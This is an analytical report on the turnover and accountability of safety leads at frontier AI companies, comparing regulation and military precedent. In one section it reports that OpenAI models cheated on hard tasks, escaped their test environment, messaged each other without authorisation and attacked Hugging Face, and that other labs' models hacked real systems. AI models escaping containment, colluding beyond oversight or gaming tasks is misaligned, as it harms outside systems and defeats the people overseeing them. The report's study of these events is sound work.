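*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, suggests that the gaps in the table matter because good risk management needs such details. The study compares twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

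The frameworks' overall scores ranged from about 8% to 35%. Gaps in governance should be easier to close than gaps in testing, because a company can write down who decides what to do about a test result without solving the difficult scientific problem of measuring whether a model could help build a weapon.

One of the criteria is whether a company has a clearly defined owner for every key risk. Others cover who makes go/no-go decisions and whether anyone has the job of challenging management. These are separate tasks under the criteria. The person who owns the cyber risk from Tern has to manage it, and a different person should be able to tell the chief executive if the owner has managed it badly.

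The scores measure what companies have published. A company with excellent internal rules would score badly if its public framework were brief, and would score well with an impressive document that nobody follows. The study is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of how safe the companies are. This limitation matters less for accountability, because a regulator or court that doesn't know who was responsible for a risk will have trouble questioning that person.

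### The European code

The European Commission's code of practice has the most detailed rules on how a company should divide responsibility. Companies that sign it agree to define four kinds of responsibility for severe risks.

Under the code, oversight normally belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body. The code assigns ownership of the risk to the senior executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they pass narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit has to assure the board that the system for managing risk works.

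Applied to Tern, this would make the head of research responsible for managing the risk and the safety lead responsible for monitoring it. The safety lead would be independent of the people trying to finish the model but would not make the decision, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to act on their advice. The code requires companies to give the people in these roles suitable resources and to let staff challenge decisions, but it does not give the monitoring executive a veto.

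The code comes close to requiring named individuals, because a company cannot assign ownership to an executive without knowing who that is. But the responsibility belongs to the position. The company does not have to publish the name, keep the person in the job for a minimum period or arrange a handover. If Tern's head of research left a week before release, the company would still comply as long as someone else took over the responsibility.

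OpenAI's governance framework shows how a company can meet these rules by assigning responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the code, and its board of directors oversees the risks for European purposes. On who decides whether to deploy a model, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives that decision to the chief executive or a designee.

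Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act itself binds companies that provide the most capable models in Europe. The Commission can fine such a company, rather than its head of research, up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover the company's internal governance practices for making sure it carries out its own processes, but the company chooses those practices. The law does not require a named safety lead or regulate how long anyone stays. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from the developer.

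OpenAI's governance framework states that a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in the United States. This correctly identifies whom the state can penalise, but not which executive accepted the risk from a particular model.

Where the California law mentions people in the safety lead's position, it mainly protects them. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents can report certain dangers without retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This should lower D for a lead who raises an alarm about Tern. However, the law does not give the lead the power to stop a release, and a company could still overrule them.

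The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went a little further and would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, with the duties and penalties on the developer. Even under the original clause, a company could have designated several people, changed them whenever it liked and given them no say over release.

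At the federal level, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, as Reuters reported, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

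Those December commitments apply to organisations, requiring each company to have a team and an auditor. A company could meet the first deadline with a temporary head of safety and replace that person in January. The standards for internal controls could better address individuals by requiring a name and date on each sign-off. An outside auditor could then check whether the person who approved Tern's release had received the concerns raised at earlier gates.

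### China's responsible persons

Chinese rules place more responsibility on individuals. The *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations*, in force since March 2022, require companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion to register them with the internet regulator and, as part of registration, to identify a person responsible for algorithm security. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires the operators of computer networks to appoint someone responsible for security, and for some violations the authorities can fine the managers directly in charge as well as the company.

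This gives a regulator a person to contact, but it doesn't show that the person has much influence over a release, and the rules do not set a minimum term. The rules also serve purposes that a safety lead elsewhere would not share, because the Chinese regulator's idea of security includes control over what people can read. The procedure is the useful part for other countries. A government could require companies to give the regulator a name and update it when the person changes, without adopting the rest of the system.

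### Should executives be personally liable?

Most laws penalise only the company, so some people argue that executives should face penalties too. One reason is that a $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power, and it may not affect the executive who made the decision. A personal fine or a ban from similar posts would affect that executive.

In the earlier example, a lead who would probably leave chose to release because the expected loss was 2 from releasing and 3 from delaying. If the law doubled the lead's personal loss in the event of harm from 100 to 200, the expected loss from releasing would become 0.4 × 0.05 × 200 = 4, and the lead would delay. If people remained liable after they left, as TSB's former chief information officer did under the British rules for senior bankers, they would also be more likely to be held responsible.

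Personal liability can also change what executives ask their staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison, so they have a strong reason to ask subordinates for written assurances and to find out what those assurances are based on. An AI executive who had to certify that Tern's safety report was complete would have a similar reason to ask whether any team had left out an awkward result.

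The comparison with accounting is limited because accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly, while nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a frontier model's remaining risk is acceptable. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a reasonable executive would have released Tern than whether an executive concealed a test result.

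A central argument against liability is that if the standard is vague, capable people may refuse the job, or take it and approve nothing. A similar dispute arose in California over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early draft would have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics objected that developers could face criminal charges over difficult technical judgements, and the bill's author then replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties.

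Liability might also make records less useful to a successor. A lead who expects a prosecutor to read their notes may stop writing down doubts. The file would then record the approvals but not the doubts, which would be lost if the lead left.

A law that holds responsible whoever signs the release could even encourage people to leave at the worst time. A lead with serious doubts about Tern could avoid the risk by resigning the week before, and a successor who had not heard about those doubts would sign in good faith. A court might then find that the first lead never approved the release and that the successor did not know about the doubts. The law, meant to solve Thompson's problem of separated knowledge and power, would have made it worse.

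Supporters of liability can reasonably answer that the duties should be narrower. A law could punish an executive for knowingly hiding a test result, for certifying a report without taking reasonable steps to check it, or for leaving without passing on a known danger. A court could enforce these duties without deciding how much risk from AI is too much. They would apply to the lead who resigned a week early, and honest notes would help an executive's defence. But they would not deter someone who sincerely believes that Tern is safe. If that person puts the probability of harm at 1% when it is really 5%, the expected cost in the example falls to 0.8 even with the higher penalty, and the release goes ahead.

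Any such duty should fall on the person with the power to decide. At OpenAI that would be the chief executive or the designee, and at Anthropic it would be both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At Google, a regulator would first have to find out who the "appropriate governance function" is. Placing liability on a safety lead who only advises would create the scapegoat that critics of individual accountability fear.

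## How often does the safety lead change while a model is being made?

OpenAI has the fullest public record of changes in safety leads of any AI company. The last three changes of head at Preparedness, its team that assesses catastrophic risks, each came after about five to eight months. Its head of safety systems, a broader post, has changed once since late 2024. If a model takes six months to make, the chance that the lead changes during that time would be roughly 20% to 60%, depending on the post. Other companies' records are too incomplete for a fair comparison.

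### OpenAI's safety posts

Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team from its creation in late 2023 until July 2024, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, moved him to a research project. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over "in the meanwhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. Weng left the company that November. Quiñonero Candela gave up the post in about March 2025 to join a healthcare team as a self-described intern. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the change about three weeks later, citing his LinkedIn page.

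OpenAI then split the team's work among several groups and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The company announced a new head of Preparedness only in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). He held the post for about five months.

The head of safety systems has a wider job that overlaps with this one. Under Johannes Heidecke, it included OpenAI's preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The table lists the main posts at OpenAI and the one comparable post at Anthropic, with some of the models released during each period.

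| Post | Holder | Dates | How it ended | Some releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Internal move | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Internal move; Weng left the company | o1 (December 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) |
| | Nobody announced | About March 2025 to February 2026 | New appointment | o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
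| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Internal move; OpenAI disputes that the team closed | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | To November 2024 | Left the company | GPT-4o |
| | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Left the company | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 |
| | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head | | GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) |
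| OpenAI, chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal | From about February 2025, on a one-year term | Left the company in July 2026 | o3, GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, vice-president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | From July 2026 | New post | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 to October 2024 | Internal change | Claude 3 (March 2024) |
| | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |

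OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, is a real case of a change between gates. Quiñonero Candela gave up his post about three weeks before the release, when the company may well have been running its final tests. Agarwal had been running the Safety Advisory Group for only two months, and OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework the day before the release. Heidecke provided some continuity, since he was head of safety systems from before the announcement until well after the release.

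OpenAI had no announced head of Preparedness while it was finishing GPT-5. No head left during those months, so counting departures would make them look stable.

Altman has also been chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023, and the chief executive decides on releases unless there is a designee. The turnover was mostly among the people who test models and advise him. Altman could therefore answer for every release in the table, but he would depend on a changing group of people to tell him what earlier tests had found.

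### Who resigned, who moved and which teams closed

All three changes at the head of Preparedness involved an internal move. Some of the loss is therefore avoidable, because a successor can still ask the previous lead what a puzzling test result meant. A safety lead's promise not to resign would have been little help in these cases. To keep Madry in the post, for example, OpenAI would have had to promise not to reassign him.

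Resignations make former leads harder to consult. Weng went on to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. A former lead who works for a competitor may be unwilling, or legally unable, to discuss an unreleased model.

Madry left OpenAI too, in May 2026, but came back in October to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither man gave Madry's formal title, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Madry had direct experience of the Preparedness Framework, but he had last run the team more than two years earlier. Most of the models he would have known were obsolete.

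OpenAI has also closed three teams with safety-related names:

- Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, closed in May 2024 as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.
- AGI Readiness closed in October 2024 when Miles Brundage resigned. Part of its work went to the company's chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, as Fortune (2024) reported.
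- Mission Alignment, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, closed in early 2026. OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He resigned that July.

These closures are easy to confuse with turnover at the release gates. Gizmodo, for example, portrayed safety leadership at OpenAI as a job with high turnover and listed five people who had left or moved. Only Heidecke, the last of them, held one of the posts in the table, so counting all five would overstate turnover at the gates. The list also misses some of that turnover, because it leaves out Madry, Quiñonero Candela and Weng, who held posts in the table too.

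In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, none of whom held a post in the table. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they dispute this and complain that they never got a written explanation.

Continuity among the staff below the safety leads may matter as much as continuity among the leads. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned in autumn 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had been at the company for three and a half years, much longer than any head of Preparedness held that post. At Boeing, too, the engineer who remembered the concern about the sensor worked well below the chief project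 engineer.

The data at this level are poor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. If this one former employee's estimate is roughly right, about half of the people who could have explained earlier work to a new lead in late 2024 had already left.

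### The changes of July and August 2026

In early July 2026 Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and now became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Chen blamed "bigger coordination challenges" on faster training and shorter release cycles. Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier say in decisions about models.

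That is a reasonable argument for integration. If the safety team sees Tern only at the end, it has to reconstruct months of decisions, however long its lead has been there. Critics reply that a safety team within research has less power to delay a model, since its boss also wants the research to succeed. Glaese's new post could improve the flow of information about Tern but also make a refusal harder.

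Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal also left in July. Her one-year term as chair of the Safety Advisory Group should have ended months earlier, so her departure may not have left the chair empty. It is hard for outsiders to tell because OpenAI's framework does not name the group's members.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior people in existing teams. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

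In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro did move to work on AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether the people who remained were still a team. For Tern, it would matter more whether anyone put the separate findings together. According to OpenAI, Jain does this, so much depends on how long she stays.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. The Next Web gives a better argument than either, which is that staff can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget about them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can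 act on what they find. A cyber specialist who stays for several models might also provide more continuity than a head of Preparedness who leaves after five months.

Other parts of OpenAI also had short tenures. Its chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months, and Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures in 2026 by the time eWeek published *OpenAI's Reset*. These departures weaken the suspicion that the company singled out safety, but a model could still change safety leads during development. Suppose OpenAI had started training the model Tern in June 2026 and released it in November. Tern would have begun under Heidecke and Scandinaro and finished under Jain and Glaese, with specialists in charge of separate risks. Jain's earlier work at the company would have made the change less disruptive, because she may already have known the model and the people testing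 it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, a role McCandlish had held for about a year. The company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later. Both men were co-founders of Anthropic, so the handover was probably easier than an outside appointment would have been.

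Anthropic's policy does not name the officer, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Kaplan still has the job. Safety teams can also change even if the officer stays. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026.

The record for the other three companies is incomplete. Google DeepMind put Anca Dragan in charge of a new AI safety and alignment organisation in early 2024, but her part, if any, in release decisions is unclear. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to its generative AI group. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced within a few weeks that they were leaving. None of these accounts includes a start date, an end date and a list of releases for a single post.

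Reporters follow OpenAI closely, its former staff talk to them, and it has had more public positions to count, so the public record doesn't show that it has the worst turnover. Even there, the news that the head of Preparedness had moved took three weeks to come out, and emerged only because he posted it himself. A similar move at a company that does not name its safety leads could easily go unnoticed.

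### How long does a model take to make?

Companies rarely announce when they start training a model, so outsiders can seldom measure a full model cycle. For GPT-4, they can measure only the last part, which took seven months from the end of training in August 2022 to OpenAI's release of the model in March 2023. Chen's memo suggests that the whole cycle is now much faster. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, though the company told Obsolete that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

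OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, judging by the date in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), GPT-5.6 in about the second week of July 2026. If each version number in between stands for one release, six releases followed GPT-5 in eleven months, or about one every two months. Some came closer together, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were 29 days apart.

The interval between releases is shorter than the time it takes to make a model, because a company works on several models at once. Two releases a month apart may also share most of their training.

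Cycles also lengthen when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Six months per cycle and two months between releases are therefore only plausible round numbers for a calculation.

### The chance of a change during one model

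The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose safety leads leave at a constant rate, after a mean of T months in the post, and a model takes L months from the start of training to release. Then

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−L / T)

If T is 24 months, a lead has about a 96% chance of staying through any one month. The chance of staying through a six-month cycle is that figure to the sixth power, or about 78%, so the chance of a change is about 22%. For a three-month cycle, the chance of a change is 12%.

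Tern may depend on three people, such as a head of safety systems, a head of Preparedness and the chair of an advisory committee. If they leave independently, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is 1 − exp(−3 × 6 / 24), or 53%.

| Mean time in post | One post, 3-month cycle | One post, 6-month cycle | At least one of three posts, 3-month cycle | At least one of three posts, 6-month cycle |
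|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35% | 58% | 72% | 92% |
| 12 months | 22% | 39% | 53% | 78% |
| 24 months | 12% | 22% | 31% | 53% |

OpenAI's record suggests roughly which row to use. Its heads of Preparedness served a total of about 21 months, excluding the gap, and the post changed hands or fell vacant three times, so the mean tenure is about seven months. Heidecke and Jain had together served about 25 months as head of safety systems by December 2026, with one change, which suggests using the bottom row.

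Those estimates are very uncertain. With only three changes in 21 months, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean time in the Preparedness post runs from about 2 to 34 months. The difference between the two posts could be due to chance.

Obsolete offers another small sample. In May 2024, OpenAI put five technical leaders on its new Safety and Security Committee. Eleven months later, two of the five were still in the same or similar roles. If people leave these roles at a constant rate, that implies a mean time in role of about 12 months, which is the middle row. The two who stayed were the head of security and the chief scientist, so a sample limited to safety leads would have shown higher turnover.

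A safety lead's departure disrupts more work when a company develops several models at once. If each model takes six months to develop and the company releases one every two months, about three are in progress at any time. A lead who leaves hands over all three, perhaps one in early training, one in internal use and one about to be released. The successor has to learn about all of them at once and is likely to start with the one nearest release.

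If the company halves the development cycle to three months and releases a model every month, each model's chance of a change of lead falls from 22% to 12%. But three models are still in progress whenever somebody leaves, so the company has as many difficult handovers a year as before, with half as long to complete each one before the next gate.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

People do not leave at a constant rate. Heidecke's departure became public within days of the GPT-5.6 release, and a conscientious lead might well wait for a release before leaving. The formula would then overstate the risk for that model. But with three models in progress, a lead who leaves at the end of one model's cycle is still leaving in the middle of the other two.

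The assumption that leads leave independently fails more seriously. Heidecke, Agarwal and Scandinaro all left their posts or the company in July 2026. In the extreme case, a company replaces all three of Tern's leads together or not at all. With T still at 24 months, the chance of at least one change in six months then falls from 53% to 22%, but the chance of losing all three, and with them any memory of the earlier gates, rises from about 1% to 22%. A company that wants to protect what its leads know should worry more about reorganisations that move them all in the same month than about average tenure.

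Pauses also make a change of lead more likely. If a company holds Tern back for three months to fix a safeguard, a six-month cycle becomes nine months, and the chance that a given lead changes rises from 22% to 31%. The delay may still be well worth it, but it means that the models with the most troubled histories are also the most likely to lose the people who know those histories.

Finally, the formula counts every change equally. Jain came from within OpenAI's safety teams, while Scandinaro came from a competitor and presumably had far more to learn about OpenAI's unreleased models.

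### Did turnover contribute to the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Heidecke's departure became public on 10 July, during the main attack. The timing may suggest a connection, and Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment were going through a messy reorganisation at the time.

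No published account shows that a change of staff caused the incident or made it worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it to the models' tendency to cheat on very hard tasks, unauthorised communication between them, missing safeguards in internal tests and the company's weak handling of early warnings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people explain the incident, so its silence about turnover doesn't show that turnover played no part. The independent review by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research is of limited help because it concentrates on how the models worked together. OpenAI also asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

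The timing counts against the simplest version of the theory. OpenAI staff saw early signs in May, more than a month before Heidecke's departure became public. When the company opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not realise that the models had been passing each other messages, or what that meant. A bad handover can lose information this way, but here it was lost between teams that existed at the same time. Keeping every lead in place would not have fixed this unless somebody had also told them.

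Turnover could still have slowed the response after 8 July, when the models got out again. OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, and a departing head of safety might have missed something he would otherwise have caught. But OpenAI found that its newer monitoring system, which was not running on those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, whoever was in charge.

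The discovery of the attack could not have prompted Heidecke's departure, which came first. It could have influenced the changes to Preparedness at the end of July, but OpenAI has given other reasons for those.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The thin record on safety leads at those two companies does not rule out turnover, but more capable models and weak containment are a simpler explanation for the incidents at all three companies. In August, when its interim head of safety had been in the job for only a month, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, according to The Next Web, so it is unclear whether the new leads pressed for it or inherited it.

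## What happened when the US military tied managers to milestones?

Since 1991, US law has required managers of major weapons programmes to stay in their jobs until their programme reaches a development milestone. This is the closest precedent for asking a safety lead to stay with a model until its next gate. Managers still left after less than three years on average, much as they had in the late 1970s, and researchers have found little evidence that longer tenure led to better programmes. All of this evidence is from weapons procurement and concerns cost and delay rather than safety.

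### How the rule works

The rule is in section 1734, *Career development*, of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. It applies to the programme manager, who is the officer or civilian running the development and purchase of a weapon, and to the manager's deputy.

When a programme begins, the Army, Navy or Air Force sets its major milestones. Each must be a clearly definable, measurable event that marks the end of a significant phase. The milestones must also match those in the programme's official baseline, which makes it harder to make up a convenient one later.

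Before taking the post, the manager signs an agreement to stay at least until the milestone closest to four years after their appointment. The service may not reassign them before then. For example, if a programme has milestones 30, 44 and 80 months after the appointment, the manager has to stay until the one at 44 months, which is closest to four years (48 months).

Where practicable, the replacement should arrive before the manager leaves so that the two overlap. A deputy who moves straight into another critical post does not have to finish the term, which makes it easier for deputies to succeed their managers.

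A service can release a manager early by granting a waiver, but only in exceptional circumstances and for reasons the regulations allow. A senior acquisition official has to put the reason in writing.

In the same section, Congress encourages managers to leave after five years or a major milestone, whichever comes later, to bring "an infusion of new ideas" into these posts.

Read literally, the rule keeps a manager in post through a moderate delay but lets them leave after a longer one. If the milestone at 44 months slips to 60, it is still the closest to 48, so the manager has to stay another 16 months. If it slips to 70, the milestone at 30 months becomes the closest. The manager has already passed that one, so they are free to go even though the programme is in serious trouble. Naming the milestone in the agreement at the start would avoid this.

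### Why Congress adopted it

Military officers usually change jobs every few years. In 1961–65, programme managers stayed for an average of 18 months, and those in the Army for only 12, although some programmes lasted more than ten years. These figures come from a 2013 history of the policy by RAND, a nonprofit research institute.

In 1973 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, observed that officers won promotion through command rather than by managing programmes well. It recommended keeping managers in post for whole phases of a programme. A directive the next year called only for tenures long enough to ensure "management continuity". By 1983 managers were staying about 30 months, but the board found that four to six years was common in industry.

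Congress required tenure agreements in the Defense Acquisition Workforce Improvement Act of 1990. The Pentagon restated the requirement in 2005 and again in 2007, after Congress told it to revise its guidance. In 2008 its head of acquisition told the Senate he expected the agreements to last about four years. RAND takes this repetition as a sign that the earlier policies may not have worked.

Congress tried a stricter rule in 2015. It called for a single manager to stay from Milestone B, the decision to begin full development, until the weapon was first ready for use. The U.S. Code calls this the "program execution period". The manager also had to sign a performance agreement within six months of starting.

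But officials could waive this rule if the period would be too long for one person, which is often likely with weapons. At first only the Secretary of Defense could grant the waiver. The next year's defence act gave that power to the senior acquisition officials below the Secretary, according to *Authority to Waive Tenure Requirement for Program Managers*, a page on the government contracting website Wifcon. This brought the decision closer to the people who might want to move the manager.

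### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The milestone rule survived the recent overhaul of defence procurement and was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026. The latest amendments, from 2021, only updated its references to other sections.

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new title for the Secretary of Defense), announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would each take charge of a group of related programmes. In *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, Lopez (2026) quotes him as saying that each would be "the single accountable official for portfolio outcomes". The Washington Times (2025) reported that people in the field considered the usual appointment of two or three years too short.

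Under the new policy, these executives and the programme managers below them serve for at least four years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Their bonuses depend partly on delivering on time, and they can lose the post for poor performance or chronic delays. Programme managers can have two-year extensions, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, by the law firm Wiley.

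Congress wrote the new executives into law that December. According to *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025), the same act repealed dozens of provisions from earlier defence acts. The 2015 rule came from one of those acts, so it may no longer apply.

It is too early to tell whether the new policy works better than the old ones, because a manager who started under it in late 2025 will not complete four years until late 2029.

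### Did managers stay?

The two best-known estimates of managers' tenure differ by a factor of two. In 2007 GAO, the congressional auditors, looked at 39 major programmes that had started since March 2001. The programmes had been in development for about 37 months on average. Their managers' average tenure was 17.2 months, which GAO noted was less than half of what Pentagon policy prescribed.

The Pentagon then asked RAND for another estimate. RAND used the regular reports on major programmes from 1997 to 2011, which name each manager and give a starting date. It counted 370 completed tenures in 136 programmes, which averaged 33.7 months. The average was 32.1 months when RAND left out the earliest and latest starting dates, and 33.2 months when it also left out unusually long and short tenures.

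People who are still in post make any such average hard to calculate. If two managers start on the same day, and one leaves after 12 months and the other after 48, their average tenure is 30 months. But a researcher who collects the data after 24 months sees only the first manager's completed tenure. Leaving out the second manager gives an average of 12 months, and counting her time so far gives 18. Both are too low because they omit the rest of her tenure, which nobody knows yet.

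GAO's figure seems to have included managers who were still in post, which would have pulled it down. A manager who had run a 37-month-old programme from the start and intended to stay for four years would have counted as 37 months at most. But this can't fully explain the low average. If the managers served one after another without gaps, an average of 17.2 months means a typical programme had about two managers in its first three years. GAO also found that many of the programmes it reviewed had several managers within a single phase, which the rule was supposed to discourage.

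RAND's main figure leaves out everyone still in post. This hardly matters for managers who started in the 1990s, all of whom had left, but it matters a great deal for recent ones. Of the 49 tenures that began in 2007, 39% were still open when RAND last collected data. The managers who had left had stayed for 25 months on average, and those who remained had already served 42. Even if all of them had left the next day, the average for the whole group would have been

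0.61 × 25 + 0.39 × 42 ≈ 32 months

Averaging only completed tenures would therefore give a figure at least seven months too low. RAND puts the error at 17 months or more, but 17 months is the difference between the two groups. The problem is worse for 2010, because all but one of the 31 managers who started that year were still in the job.

RAND therefore used a standard statistical method for events that haven't happened yet. For each length of time, it estimated the chance that a manager would stay at least that long. A manager who has been in post for 20 months counts as having stayed at least 20 months, so RAND didn't have to guess when they would leave. The table shows the results, which exclude tenures that ended within 180 days because many of those were probably temporary appointments.

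| When the manager started | Chance of staying at least two years | Chance of staying at least three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 or earlier | About 75% | 41% |
| 2006 or 2007 | About 75% | 64% |
| 2008 or later | About 87% | About 50% |

RAND could not tell whether managers stayed longer after the 2007 guidance. Those who started after it seem to have stayed longer than those who started before 2006, but the groups were small and so many of the recent managers were still in the job that the differences could be due to chance. RAND added that even a lasting increase might have had some cause other than the guidance.

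A longer-term comparison shows no sign that the law produced a large, lasting increase in tenure. Average tenure was already about 32 months in the mid-1970s, well before Congress passed the law, and RAND's average for completed tenures two to three decades later was only slightly higher. The studies used different methods, so this comparison could miss small changes.

RAND's figures don't show how many managers broke their agreements, because RAND did not compare departures with individual agreements. A manager who left after 30 months may have reached the agreed milestone or received a waiver.

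According to RAND, the law had a weak effect, probably because officers who want promotion generally have to move to other posts. RAND saw no obvious way to enforce the agreements and doubted that tenure policies would work consistently until a long stay helped an officer's career. Managers might also leave because a more important programme urgently needed a manager, because the Pentagon cancelled their programme, or because they had performed badly.

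Older figures also suggest that career systems matter. Managers replaced between January 1982 and August 1984 had held their posts for an average of 47 months in the Navy, 37 in the Army and 23 in the Air Force. All three services belonged to the same department and received the same general guidance. Differences in how they managed officers' careers could plausibly explain the gap, though the services also buy different kinds of weapons.

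### Did longer tenure lead to better programmes?

The best argument for long tenure comes from the companies that GAO compared with the Pentagon in 2005. GAO's examples included the Toyota Avalon, a family car, and a Siemens medical imaging system. Toyota's chief engineers, who each lead the development of a car and answer for the result, are a well-known model of this kind of manager.

According to GAO, these firms were able to keep their managers until a project ended because of how they planned and supported projects. They improved their products in small steps instead of trying to meet every need at once. Each project was therefore shorter, and both the manager and the senior leaders who supported the project could see it through. The firms started a project only when they had the money, people and technology for it, and managers generally didn't have to win support for their projects.

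Pentagon programmes competed for money, and managers had reasons to give optimistic estimates and delay tests that might produce bad news. A manager who stayed longer might therefore only have spent longer defending the original estimate. Managers also told GAO that they couldn't fairly be held accountable when so much was outside their control. Copying Toyota's rule on tenure without its shorter projects and stronger managers would probably have achieved little.

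Keith Snider of the Naval Postgraduate School directly tested the link between managers and results in *An Analysis of the Relationship Between the Professionalism of Defense Acquisition Program Managers...* (2011). He noted that Congress had spent decades trying to improve managers' qualifications and tenure, yet he could find no study showing that either affected a programme's results.

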